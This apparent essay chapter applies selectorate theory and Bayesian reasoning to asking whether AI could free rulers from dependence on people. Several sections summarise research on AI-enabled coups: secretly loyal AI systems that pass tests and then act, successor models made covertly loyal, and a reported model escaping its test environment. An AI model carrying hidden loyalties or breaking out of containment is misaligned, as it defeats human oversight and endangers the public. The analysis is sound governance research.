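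### When a bad leader imitates a good one

If every self-serving leader imitates the public-spirited ones because they face the same incentives, conduct does not reveal character. This is called *pooling*. It requires that a leader need other people, and that those people be willing to keep her if she behaves well and remove her if she doesn't.

*Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability* (Gilli and Li, 2021) examines when a bad dictator has a reason to imitate a good one. In its model, insiders can remove the dictator in a coup and ordinary citizens can revolt. Gilli and Li call the insiders the selectorate, but the group is closer to a winning coalition. The insiders know the dictator's character, while the citizens see only her policies.

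Suppose insiders know that a dictator is bad. If citizens are too weak to revolt, she has no reason to behave well, because strong insiders will remove her and weak ones will keep her whatever she does. She imitates a good dictator only if citizens would revolt over a bad policy but not over a good one, and the private gain from the bad policy isn't too large. If insiders don't know her character, strong ones have to judge her by her policies, which gives her a reason to choose good ones.

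The insiders' strength depends on φ, their chance of keeping a place under the next dictator. If they share patronage worth X, each gets X/φ under a dictator they know to be bad. After a coup, each has only a φ chance of the same payment, which is worth X on average. But there is also a probability π that the new dictator is good, which would bring everyone a benefit of Δ. The insiders remove a bad dictator if X + πΔ is greater than X/φ, or equivalently if

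φ > X/(X + πΔ)

If X and Δ are both 1 and half of all potential dictators are good, insiders will turn against a bad ruler only if they have a better than two-thirds chance of keeping their places. This is the loyalty norm again, since insiders who could easily lose their places will put up with a bad ruler.

Gilli and Li offer the model as one explanation of why some dictators get worse. Robert Mugabe expanded health care and education in his first decade in power in Zimbabwe, but his later rule brought economic collapse, torture and killings. The Shah of Iran gave women the vote and built schools before his government became much more repressive in the 1970s. Perhaps insiders had learned what these men were like, so they no longer gained anything by pretending to be better. Their conduct could also have worsened because of economic trouble, or because they became more secure the longer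 they ruled.

If AI freed a ruler from both insiders and citizens, she would be like Gilli and Li's dictator with weak insiders and weak citizens. Her conduct would then reveal her character, but nobody could remove her.

### An example with Bayes' rule

*Bayes' rule* is the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Suppose observers think a new leader is equally likely to be public-spirited or self-serving. Both kinds of leader need supporters, so both usually behave well, the public-spirited leader 95 percent of the time and the self-serving one 90 percent. By Bayes' rule, each good act multiplies the odds that the leader is public-spirited by 95/90, or about 1.06, so one good act raises the probability from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

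The table shows how the result changes with the rates of good conduct. The second row describes leaders whom no one could punish.

| Public-spirited leader behaves well | Self-serving leader behaves well | Probability of public spirit after one good act | After twenty good acts | After one bad act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 75% | 33% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% | almost 100% | 7% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

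A long record helps when the rates are close, but not when they are equal. However, the 75 percent figure assumes that the twenty acts are independent. A self-serving leader might decide when she takes office to behave well until she is secure. Her twenty good acts would then follow from one decision, and observers should treat them as a single act.

If well-intentioned leaders behave well 95 percent of the time and self-serving leaders 90 percent, self-serving leaders misbehave twice as often, and one bad act offsets the evidence from about thirteen good ones. A scandal can therefore reveal more about a leader's character than years of ordinary good government, but only if the leader's situation didn't push both kinds of leader towards the same bad act.

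The example also shows why a good record can be a poor reason to free a leader from constraints. Suppose the leader with twenty good acts no longer needs supporters, so the rates of good conduct become 95 and 30 percent. Observers should expect her to behave well about 79 percent of the time. A new leader who has no record but still needs supporters would behave well 92.5 percent of the time. Similarly, in Besley's model, re-electing a politician who behaved well makes sense only if she is more likely to behave well in her last term than a newcomer is in a first one.

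People may find this comparison hard to make. In a 1967 experiment by the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris, students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and rated how much each writer really supported him, on a scale from 10 to 70. When the writers had chosen their side, the average ratings were 60 for the pro-Castro writers and 17 for the anti-Castro writers. When a lottery had assigned the sides, the averages should have been about equal, but they were 44 and 23. The students allowed for the lottery, but not nearly enough, unless some of them doubted that it had taken place.

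*Fundamental Errors in the Voting Booth* (Glaeser and Ponzetto 2017) adds this mistake to a model much like Besley's. Voters in the model overestimate how many politicians are always honest or always corrupt, and underestimate how many respond to incentives. After a good first term, they expect the leader to keep behaving well even without elections, so they are too willing to make her a dictator. But the mistake also gives politicians more reason to behave well, because voters give them too much credit for good conduct. The paper doesn't test whether real voters give up democracy for this reason, but the experiment makes it plausible.

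### How much imitation there is

In practice, bad leaders don't always seem to imitate good ones. Aruoba and colleagues estimated how much bad American governors do so, using approval ratings for 93 periods in office, nearly all since 1978. They assumed that good governors always make a strong effort and that bad ones make one only if it helps them win re-election.

Nobody can observe a governor's type, so researchers inferred the mix of types from patterns in the ratings. Governors rated highly in their first term tended to be rated highly in their second (a correlation of 0.36), which suggests lasting differences between governors. But some governors' ratings fell steeply after re-election, as we would expect if those governors had been imitating good governors.

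They estimated that 52 percent of governors were good, and that 27 percent of the bad ones made a strong effort in their first term. If voters could see effort directly, 42 percent of the bad ones would make a strong effort, and a strong first term would raise the probability that a governor was good from 52 to 72 percent. A strong first term would therefore be much more informative than good conduct in the example, where the rates were 95 and 90 percent. Imitation by bad governors still reduced the benefits of selection by about 30 percent, and discipline accounted for about two-thirds of what voters gained from allowing a second term.

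These figures don't measure only public spirit, because a "bad" governor in this study may just be incompetent. They also concern ordinary effort, which elections reward unreliably. A strong effort raised a governor's chance of re-election only from 45 to 72 percent, so many bad governors didn't think it was worth the trouble. A governor who tried to cancel an election would face much more certain punishment. Self-serving governors are therefore likely to resemble good ones most in avoiding grave abuses of power, which are what people fear most from whoever controls advanced AI.

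Another test is whether replacing a leader changes much. Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, cite research by Jones and Olken on countries that lost their leaders unexpectedly. Economic growth changed significantly when the leader was an autocrat, but less clearly in democracies. Pooling would produce this pattern, since a new democratic leader faces the same voters as the old one. Democratic leaders may also have less power over the economy, in which case growth would not reveal their character even if they behaved very differently.

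### Conduct that remains informative

By Bayes' rule, an act is good evidence of public spirit if a public-spirited leader would have been much more likely to do it than a self-serving leader in the same position. Most acts in a typical record fail this test. For example, both kinds of leader would build popular hospitals before an election.

Good conduct reveals more about a leader's character when it goes against the leader's own interest. Maskin and Tirole argue in *The Politician and the Judge* that officials who face re-election may pander to public opinion and neglect the welfare of minorities. A self-serving politician would rarely protect an unpopular minority when doing so could lose her the election.

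However, a leader may also make a sacrifice because she expects to gain from it later. In Besley's condition, a self-serving politician will forgo a private gain of up to β(μ + E) to stay in office, where μ + E is the total value of another term to her. If β is 0.9, she will give up as much as 90 for a term worth 100, and as much as 900 for a term worth 1,000. Control of advanced AI might be worth far more than any ordinary office, so even good behaviour that required a large sacrifice would be weaker evidence of good character if the leader expected it to help her win that control.

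Giving up power is harder to explain as a bid for more power, though it could still be one. George Washington resigned his command in 1783, after winning the war, and went home to his farm. The decision impressed people partly because few victorious generals had done the same, and it helped make him president six years later. To judge a resignation, observers need to know what the leader expected in return and whether she could have stayed.

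A leader can also bind herself, for example by giving an independent court control over appointments to the police. Suppose 40 percent of public-spirited leaders would do this and only 10 percent of self-serving ones. This one act would raise the probability that she is public-spirited from 50 to 80 percent, which is higher than twenty routine good acts raised it in the earlier example. It would also make her later conduct depend less on her character. But the act reveals her character only if she expects the restriction to last. If she foresees that AI will let her do without the police, she gives up little by handing over control of their appointments.

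How leaders treat people whose support they don't need is informative because they have less reason to pretend. Leopold II's conduct in the Congo is therefore better evidence of his character than his conduct in Belgium. Mugabe's early record also looks worse by this test. While his government was expanding schools and clinics in the 1980s, his soldiers killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, where most people supported a rival party. Observers who gave more weight to those killings than to the clinics would have been less surprised by his later rule.

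Kindness to powerless people is weaker evidence of a leader's character than cruelty is, because voters or foreign governments may be watching. A leader may also care about some powerless people and not others.

### Habits, selection and mixed motives

The example treats character as fixed, but long practice may form real values. A leader who obeys the courts for twenty years out of fear may come to believe in them. Suppose both kinds of leader behave well equally often, and each year a self-serving leader has a 2 percent chance of becoming public-spirited. Over twenty years, the probability that a leader is public-spirited rises from 50 to 67 percent. This rise comes entirely from self-serving leaders changing, because the record still does not reveal the character a leader started with.

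This is a serious objection, and it gives a reason to trust old institutions more than new ones. But public-spirited leaders can also become cynical, and if they did so at the same rate, the probability would stay at 50 percent. A habit may also depend on the conditions in which it formed. A leader who has learned to consult her colleagues because they can remove her may not consult people who can't, and holding great power may itself change her.

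Another objection is that institutions select for character before anyone reaches high office. *Principled Agents?* (Besley 2007) argues that good government depends on how a country selects its political class as well as on incentives. The economist James Buchanan argued instead that improvement comes from better rules, not from choosing "morally superior agents".

If Besley is right, observers should not start from even odds that a leader is public-spirited. Suppose institutions have already ensured that 80 percent of leaders are. If public-spirited leaders perform a given good act 95 percent of the time and other leaders 90 percent of the time, seeing a leader do it once raises the probability that she is public-spirited only to 81 percent. Her own record still adds little, but observers would have good reason to trust her because of how she was chosen. They should expect her to behave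 well 82 percent of the time if she no longer needed anyone's support.

However, selection depends on a test, and tests are weaker when self-serving leaders imitate public-spirited ones, which is called pooling. In *Who Gets on Top in Democracy?*, Cooter describes elections as filters that remove the worst characters, and argues that more elections filter better, up to a point. Suppose a politician is equally likely to be public-spirited or self-serving, and public-spirited politicians pass each test 95 percent of the time while self-serving ones pass 90 percent of the time. If she passes five independent tests, the probability that she is public-spirited rises only to 57 percent. If self-serving politicians passed each test only 30 percent of the time, it would rise to over 99 percent. Repeated elections are therefore good at finding public-spirited leaders only if self-serving ones often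 fail to imitate them.

It also matters who seeks power. In Besley's model of politicians' pay, self-serving people are more eager to enter politics because they expect to take more from it, and higher salaries help by attracting more public-spirited candidates. Control of advanced AI without accountability would offer private gains larger than any salary, so it might attract unusually self-serving candidates.

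The example also oversimplifies by dividing leaders into two kinds. Most people have mixed motives, and behave well when their conscience and their fear of punishment together outweigh the temptation. Suppose temptations range from 0 to 100, with every size equally likely, and the expected punishment for giving in is worth 60. A leader whose conscience is worth 40 will never give in, and neither will one whose conscience is worth 90, so their records will be identical. Without punishment, the first will give in 60 percent of the time and the second 10 percent.

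Even if leaders have mixed motives, a perfect record rules out those with very little conscience. It is stronger evidence of conscience if the leader faced large temptations and had little to fear from misconduct. But it can't show how she would respond to a temptation much larger than any she has faced, and control of advanced AI could be one.

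## Which kinds of dependence AI could remove, and which would remain

Control of advanced AI would tempt a leader more than ordinary office does only if it freed her from people who could punish her. Premise 3 of the argument about AI is that it could. A leader needs other people for several purposes, though writers on the subject often treat these as a single need, and AI could remove one need while leaving the others.

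### Supporters, workers and enforcers

A leader needs a winning coalition (W) to hold office. She needs people's labour and taxes to pay for the government, including whatever she gives her supporters. She also needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out her orders.

One person can meet all these needs, as a soldier in a democracy does by voting, paying taxes and following orders. But AI could remove one need and leave another. Suppose AI does most of the paid work in a country, and the president gets her revenue by taxing data centres. She no longer needs workers, but she still has to leave if she loses an election, because the army will obey her successor. Now suppose people still do the work, but the police and army are machines that obey only her. She can ignore the election result, but a general strike would still cut off her revenue.

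Past rulers have differed a great deal in whose support and labour they needed:

| | Supporters needed to hold office | Labour and taxes | People needed to carry out orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected president in her first term | Millions of voters | From most citizens | Yes |
| American governor in her last term | None for the next election | From most citizens | Yes |
| Saudi king | Part of the royal family | Little from citizens, because oil pays | Yes |
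| Leopold II in the Congo | The Force Publique | Forced labour | Yes |

The last column never changes. Some rulers have managed without votes or taxes, but none has managed without people to carry out orders.

A ruler's need for human enforcers also helps preserve her dependence on voters and workers. A president who has machines to enforce her orders can ignore voters, and she may be able to force strikers back to work, as Leopold's army forced the Congolese to collect rubber.

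### Replacing people who might refuse

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. The government can't treat them, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. The forces can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organisations.

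An AI army might do neither. In their report on *AI-enabled coups* for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three developments that could help one person or a small group to seize power:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A head of state might push for military AI to put her commands first, whatever the law says.
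- The people who build AI systems could make them secretly loyal. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
- A few officials or company executives could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or attacking computers.

A leader with loyal AI would not need human enforcers, and plotters with sole access to superhuman AI would not need to recruit experts. A president who replaced her generals with software would have less to fear from generals but more from programmers, who could make the army secretly loyal to someone else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that foreign enemies could also seize an automated army by hacking it.

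A successful coup might also be harder to reverse. Human supporters can change their minds, retire or die, and a ruler has to keep winning over their replacements. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would be much easier to make AI supporters permanently loyal, because their builders could store and copy their values unchanged. The Forethought report adds that a new ruler could replace even the people who had helped with the coup. Those people should therefore hesitate to help, just as potential defectors in selectorate theory hesitate when they fear the challenger will exclude them.

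### Replacing workers and taxpayers

A government could stop needing workers without any coup. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *gradual disempowerment* for a process in which people lose influence because AI replaces them in one role after another, possibly without anyone planning it. Companies that keep human workers lose business to companies that don't, and governments automate because they fear falling behind their rivals. People have visible influence through voting and consumer choice, but Kulveit and colleagues think they may have more influence, unnoticed, because economies and states can't work without them.

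About 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for more than a century. If most of that income went to the owners of AI instead, governments would raise more of their revenue from those owners and have less reason to invest in citizens' education and health. Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", by analogy with the resource curse that afflicts some oil states.

Carvalho writes that European elites gave up some wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared revolt and because riots and strikes disrupted industry. AI could weaken both motives, since machines could do the work and surveillance could suppress unrest. He cites research finding that local governments in China bought AI facial recognition after protests and that these purchases helped prevent further unrest.

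Carvalho compares the result unfavourably with feudalism. A medieval lord needed a steward to run his estate, a clerk to keep the accounts, a blacksmith, a butcher and peasants to grow his food. He treated many of them badly, but he lived among them and had traditional obligations to them. A rich family that owns a car factory today needs workers to make the cars and customers to buy them, and it pays tax at several points in the process. With sufficiently good AI, the family could convert the factory to make robots that grow its food, build its houses and serve its dinner. It would then need neither workers nor customers, and there would be no sales or wages for the government to tax.

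This last step creates a problem for rulers too. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall just as more people need welfare payments, so governments would have to make a deal with AI companies, which would gain a say in what the state pays for. Governments would then depend on the owners of a few companies for revenue instead of on millions of workers, and those owners could bargain much harder than any individual taxpayer. A ruler could escape this only if the state owned the AI or could seize it.

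### How much governments have automated

Governments have announced more automation than they have carried out. According to the Dubai Media Office, the United Arab Emirates decided in April 2026 to move half of its government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. A Russian minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of his country's officials. In a June 2026 essay, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier reported that US federal agencies had listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70 percent more than in the last year of the Biden administration.

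These figures don't show how many officials a government could do without. The American list counts planned uses the same as active ones, and a tool that helps an official draft letters doesn't replace the official. A month after the original plan, the Dubai Media Office announced that the Emirates had approved a programme to train 80,000 federal employees to work with AI. A government that expected to stop needing these employees soon would have little reason to train them.

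AI can also make officials more obedient without replacing them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, points out that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't see everything they do or think. An official who dislikes an order can work slowly, leak it or raise a legal objection. AI tools can combine records from separate systems, making it possible to find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Officials would then be less able to refuse orders, even though the ministry would have as many staff as before and look the same from outside.

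China has tried something similar. A system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. The officials under surveillance objected, and local governments began to withdraw it in 2019. So the state still needed its officials badly enough that they could get rid of a machine designed to watch them. (The system was looking for corruption, which is a good thing to look for. But software that can find a hidden bribe can probably find a hidden political opinion too.)

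### The engineers who remain

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky uses Zero Trust as an example in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), which discusses an article he wrote with the security technologist Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*. Dictators often promote loyal mediocrities because capable subordinates are dangerous. AI seems to solve this problem, because a machine could be both capable and loyal. The head of the Russian network RT has boasted that some of its news presenters are generated by AI. They need no salary and won't hold up an anti-war sign during a broadcast, as a Russian television editor did in 2022.

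Gunitsky and Schneier object that engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the AI. These engineers would be few, and the ruler couldn't judge their work. They could decide which threats reached her. During a rebellion, they could delay an alert by a few hours or make a camera network fail at the right moment. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes overthrew them.

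Gunitsky and Schneier's best evidence comes from Russia. When technology workers began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and exempted their employers from taxes. Gunitsky thinks it had to win over the whole profession because it couldn't know in advance which few engineers it would need. That is plausible, but Russia's banks and factories also needed programmers, so the government may have offered the benefits to protect the economy rather than because it feared these workers. Gunitsky and Schneier's examples of guards abandoning a ruler are Roman, and they don't cite a case of engineers bringing down a government.

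If they are right, the engineers would be a small winning coalition whose members are hard to replace, so selectorate theory can suggest what would follow. In the simple bidding model with revenue of 100, a ruler who needs ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000 keeps about 74. If only twelve people can fill those ten positions, a defector will very likely find a place under the next ruler, so the loyalty norm is weak and the ruler keeps only 12.5. Spending on public goods is 25 in both cases, so the money the ruler loses goes to the engineers.

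Engineers could therefore remain a serious danger to a dictator without doing much for anyone else. Gunitsky and Schneier give good reasons to doubt that a ruler could reach a coalition of zero, but the argument about AI doesn't depend on that. A democracy's good record comes from a time when its leaders needed millions of people, and it would be out of date even if they still needed a dozen engineers.

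Individual engineers might refuse to help with something monstrous, as soldiers sometimes do. But a ruler who needs only a small group has fewer moral objections to overcome, and she can choose its members carefully.

### Renting AI from abroad

Most autocracies can't build the most capable AI themselves, so Gunitsky expects many of the praetorians to be foreigners. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will run the giant data centre central to the Emirates' plans. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order at the end of the month. An autocrat whose police relied on one of those models would have lost access to it during that time.

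Hardware creates a similar weakness. The investigative outlet The Insider reports that sanctions force Russia and North Korea to buy AI chips at inflated prices through semi-legal schemes.

Depending on another country can restrain a ruler, but it makes her answer to that country's government instead of her own people. She may even prefer this. Gunitsky notes that rulers have long hired foreign guards because foreigners have no local loyalties. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid an American contractor half a billion dollars to raise a foreign battalion that could put down revolts. If the US government cared mainly about oil and military bases, it might let an ally use American AI against protesters.

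The objection also applies least to the United States and China, the countries that matter most here. Both build their own leading models, so neither government would have to rent them from a rival. Other governments might not always have to rent, either. Carvalho considers a future in which advanced AI is cheap enough to run on ordinary computers anywhere. He welcomes this because AI companies could no longer threaten to cut off their customers. But it would also let a dictator keep a copy that no foreign government could switch off.

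### Whether AI will maintain AI

One could object to Gunitsky and Schneier that AI will do the engineers' jobs too. Gunitsky thinks AI will need human staff for the foreseeable future, though he says a prominent AI researcher told him it would soon be fully autonomous.

The researcher's view looks reasonable at the end of 2026. AI already writes much of the code at the companies that develop it and does a growing share of their research. In April, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find weaknesses in operating systems and other important software without expert help, including some that thousands of developers had missed. Schneier and Barath Raghavan described this in an essay. Finding and fixing faults is a large part of maintaining any computer system, so it would be unwise to count on the work being too hard for machines to do without human engineers.

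Even if AI did the engineers' work, they would keep some power because someone must check that the AI is loyal. A ruler who can't judge an engineer's work can't judge an AI's either. She could have a second AI inspect the first, but she would need a reason to trust the second, and if one company built both, they might share a secret loyalty. The Forethought report describes how a chief executive could tell his AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could then design its successors, without any other person knowing.

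AI that maintains AI would therefore help some controllers much more than others. The head of an AI company may be able to replace the staff who could expose him, which would remove one check on such companies. A president who buys the system from that company would no longer depend on her own engineers, but she would depend on the company's head.

The AI might not be loyal to anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test, and the model broke out of its isolated environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters for the test, but it hadn't wanted this to happen. A ruler whose AI security forces behaved this way would no longer depend on people, but she would face a risk she couldn't measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse think badly designed AI might take control from humans altogether.

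The need for engineers is therefore a weak long-term safeguard. It may still matter a good deal for some years, because a leader will still need a few people to agree before getting rid of everyone else.

### Errors in prediction

Surveillance has weaknesses that better engineers may not be able to remove. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes one, the "autocrat's calibration dilemma." A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for calling someone risky. The government punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash if the threshold is low, and misses real opponents if it is high.

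The problem is severe because real opponents are rare. In a country of 50 million adults, 5,000 might be organising a revolt. A system that catches 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 4,500 organisers and about 500,000 innocent people. More than 99 percent of the people flagged would be innocent. If officials raised the threshold so that the system wrongly flagged only one person in 10,000, the number of innocent people flagged would fall to about 5,000. But if the system then caught only 40 percent of the organisers, 3,000 of them would remain free.

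People also avoid detection by wearing masks, using coded language and moving from public posts to private chats. Beijing judges local officials by how quiet their districts are, which gives them a reason to manipulate the figures. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China therefore swings between tightening and suddenly loosening its controls. Their example is late 2022, when people across the country held up blank sheets of paper to protest against covid lockdowns and the government soon dropped most of the restrictions. This shows that a backlash can force the Chinese government to retreat, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because the protesters were objecting to lockdowns of whole cities, not to a computer's predictions about individuals.

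Better predictions can make the dilemma much milder, although Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that no update will remove every error. If the imaginary system caught 99 percent of the organisers and wrongly flagged one person in 100,000, it would miss 50 organisers and flag about 500 innocent people, which many dictators would accept.

Some governments will also accept many errors if the victims have little power. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes how Chinese authorities in Xinjiang combined biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghurs. The calibration dilemma restrains a ruler only if punishing innocent people harms her, which depends on whether those people, or the police who must arrest them, can do anything about it.

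At present the police can refuse a ruler's orders. Lian's article *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, in the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy, points out that a camera can identify a protester, but a person usually has to make the arrest, and that person may shirk, defect or disobey. This is a strong objection to the idea that surveillance alone frees a ruler from dependence on her subordinates, but it would no longer apply if machines made the arrests.

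Citizens can use AI too. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that it helps activists organise and makes it harder for autocrats to hide corruption. This could make voters and protesters more effective while a ruler still needs people. If she no longer did, her opponents might know about her corruption but be unable to remove her.

### New elites who owe everything to the leader

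AI could also free a leader from her old supporters by making new ones rich. In an interview that *Fortune* republished as *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), the political scientist José Kaire discusses how dictators respond when their economies change. His research is mainly about autocracies that opened their markets. Human rights abuses increased in about half of them, including Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal, although many people had expected open markets to make autocracies freer.

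In Kaire's explanation, a leader's treatment of the opposition depends on how strong the party officials, officers and other insiders are. Strong insiders fear that a new business class will replace them, and they might remove a leader who lets this happen. He reassures them by cracking down on the opposition. In Mexico, presidents repressed opponents they had long tolerated to compensate the party elite for economic reforms. A leader with weak insiders has no need to do this. So a ruler's dependence on powerful insiders can make him treat everyone else worse, and losing some forms of dependence is not necessarily bad for the public.

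Kaire thinks AI might let leaders weaken their insiders. In China, one of Xi Jinping's closest allies runs the commission that oversees science and technology. The state has promoted AI companies that follow Xi's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. If these companies produce a new elite whose success depends on Xi, he could rely on that elite instead of the party's old guard.

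In that case W might not change. Xi would still need supporters, but he could ruin them more easily than they could remove him. Kaire says nobody knows yet how far this has gone. Still, this is the only route that doesn't require robot soldiers or automated ministries, since an AI boom and a leader who controls access to its profits would be enough.

### An AI that refuses orders

Builders could design AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as many soldiers would. A leader would then still need the systems to obey her, and they might refuse. However, they would differ in important ways from supporters she must win over.

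A leader might win over a general by offering an estate or a ministry, but these would not win over an AI that refused to fire on protesters. The theory's bidding model therefore doesn't cover such an AI. She may be able to retrain or replace it, though, and then she doesn't need its consent. How much it restrains her depends on who can change it. It doesn't restrain her if she can change it alone, but if she needs the agreement of a court, the legislature and the company that built it, she has to win over those people.

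A ruler who controlled parliament could pass an emergency law that made an order lawful, and an AI that refused only unlawful orders would then obey it. A human soldier might still refuse to shoot people who looked like his cousins.

Copies of one model would also refuse differently from an army of individuals. Suppose a crackdown needs 1,000 soldiers and fails if more than 20 refuse. If each soldier independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, about 50 will refuse and the crackdown will almost certainly fail. If 1,000 copies of one AI all make the same decision, and the chance of refusal is 5 percent, the crackdown has a 95 percent chance of going ahead. Real soldiers' decisions aren't independent either, because soldiers watch one another, but a few unusually brave soldiers can start a mutiny, and identical machines wouldn't vary in this way.

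The leader could also find out beforehand whether an AI would obey. Much of the protection that human forces provide comes from a leader's uncertainty about what they would do. She can't ask her generals whether they would help her cancel an election without revealing that she is thinking about it. But she could ask a private copy of an AI a thousand times, with different wording each time, and act only when she knew the answer.

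On the other hand, an AI that reliably refused would do so everywhere, and it would have no family to threaten. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries might sign a treaty that verifiably limits what their automated armies can do. A country could try to bind its own army in the same way. Such an army might protect a constitution better than human soldiers do, provided no single person or company could alter its systems. The Forethought report recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying the most important ones from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for one person to control them all.

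### Which dependence could go first

Officials' ability to resist quietly will probably disappear first. Governments can monitor officials using only records they already hold and software that already exists, without replacing the officials. China's experience with Zero Trust suggests that officials will oppose monitoring while a government still needs them, but this may become harder as AI takes over more of their work.

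Soldiers and police will probably take longer to replace, because their work is physical and armies are cautious about handing weapons to machines. A war could speed up their replacement. The need for workers and taxpayers should fade sooner in office work than in nursing or construction. Voters may seem to keep their power longest, because a government can go on holding elections after it no longer needs to respect the results, whether or not it still chooses to.

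The usual measures of democracy may miss all this, so it would be better to watch what people can successfully refuse to do:

- When officials leak or delay an order they think is illegal, does the government find them within days, and does the order go ahead anyway?
- When public employees strike, do tax collection and policing continue as normal?
- How many people have to agree before someone can change the instructions of the AI systems that the police and army use? If the answer falls from several institutions to one office, the leader has gained a great deal of freedom, even if every soldier is still in uniform.
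- Does most government revenue still come from people's wages and spending, or from a few AI companies?

Governments also show which groups they need by trying to please them. Russia gave its programmers cheap mortgages and kept them out of the army. If it began conscripting them and its surveillance systems kept running, that would be good evidence that it no longer needed them.

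## What a ruler who needs no one might do

If AI left a ruler with no supporters to pay, selectorate theory could not predict how she would treat people, because that would depend on what she wanted. People who try to imagine such a ruler tend to make one of these predictions:

- She would neglect people or take what they have. This assumes that rulers provide for people mainly because they need them, and that few rulers care much about strangers.
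- Power would corrupt her. This assumes that people who face no check become more selfish or cruel, even if they start out decent.
- She would be benevolent. This assumes that past rulers were cruel mostly to reward cronies, extract labour or remove rivals, and that most people wish others well when it costs them little.

The predictions of neglect and benevolence share the assumption that a ruler who needs no one has no practical reason to treat people well or badly. They differ on how much she would care about them. The prediction of corruption is about whether she would keep caring.

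In August 2026, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, two members of the online forum LessWrong, debated the question in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*. Herd was guardedly optimistic, but cousin_it was not. They privately exchanged and revised drafts for about ten rounds and still disagreed when they published. Both imagined a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, that obeyed whoever controlled it.

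### What people who are not needed would get

A ruler can neglect people without being wicked. If AI gradually replaced their work, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, she might let schools close simply because closing them harmed nothing she cared about.

Herd answers that even a little generosity from the ruler would make everyone else much better off. If AI made the world economy 1,000 times larger and the ruler gave away 1 percent of it, everyone else would share ten times what the whole world produces today.

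But she might not give away even 1 percent, or might not give it to people alive now. As cousin_it points out, a ruler with resources to spare for her "favorite creatures" could choose a few people and discard the rest, or create new creatures she liked better.

He also argues that if several rulers competed, those who cared least about ordinary people would win, because helping people uses up resources. The size of this effect depends on how much they give. If each ruler's economy would double every year with everything reinvested, then after ten years a ruler who gave away 1 percent a year would be about 10 percent behind a rival who gave nothing, and one who gave away 10 percent a year would be 65 percent behind. A ruler who made small gifts would therefore fall behind much more slowly than one who made large gifts, and small gifts might be enough to make people rich. In a close arms race,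 though, even a 10 percent gap could matter.

People are in more danger if they have something the ruler wants. The model in *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) predicts that governments are most likely to kill large numbers of people in polarised countries that have large incomes from natural resources, institutions that limit how the income can be shared, and unproductive labour. The paper's data on countries and ethnic groups confirm the importance of oil, gas and diamonds. A government that kills productive workers loses what they would have made, but it can still earn income from oil without them.

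This supports the fear that people would be less safe if their work no longer mattered. But it also fits Herd's view that rulers usually kill for a practical reason, because these victims might otherwise have claimed part of the money. A ruler nobody could challenge would not have to share anything.

The debaters disagree in a similar way about the treatment of Native Americans. To cousin_it, it shows what happens to people whose labour a powerful society doesn't need. Herd replies that the United States wanted their land, and that a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't have to take anyone's. Neither mentions that the settlers who wanted the land could often vote, while most Native Americans could not. The government was rewarding its supporters at other people's expense, so the case is a poor guide to a ruler with no supporters to reward, but it shows that a fairly large coalition can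 treat people outside it appallingly.

India is a better example of neglect. As cousin_it notes, famines killed many millions of people under British rule. India has had severe food shortages since independence, but none has killed people on the scale of the Bengal famine of 1943, so cousin_it slightly overstates the change when he says the famines stopped at independence. British officials had no need to starve Indians, but they had much less to lose from a famine than a government that Indians could vote out.

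### The argument that secure power improves people

Herd accepts that power and cruelty have often gone together, but he blames the competition for power. A king who lost his throne might be tortured to death along with his family, so he had a strong reason to kill anyone who might take it. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would not have that reason. Herd therefore thinks secure power "probably purifies".

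His argument depends partly on his view that most people have more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that circumstances shape character more than people usually suppose. He thinks complete safety would bring out the best in them and, over decades or centuries, make them better people. An honest superintelligence could also correct their mistakes. He expects most rulers to end up wanting other people to be free and well off, while keeping a great deal for their own projects.

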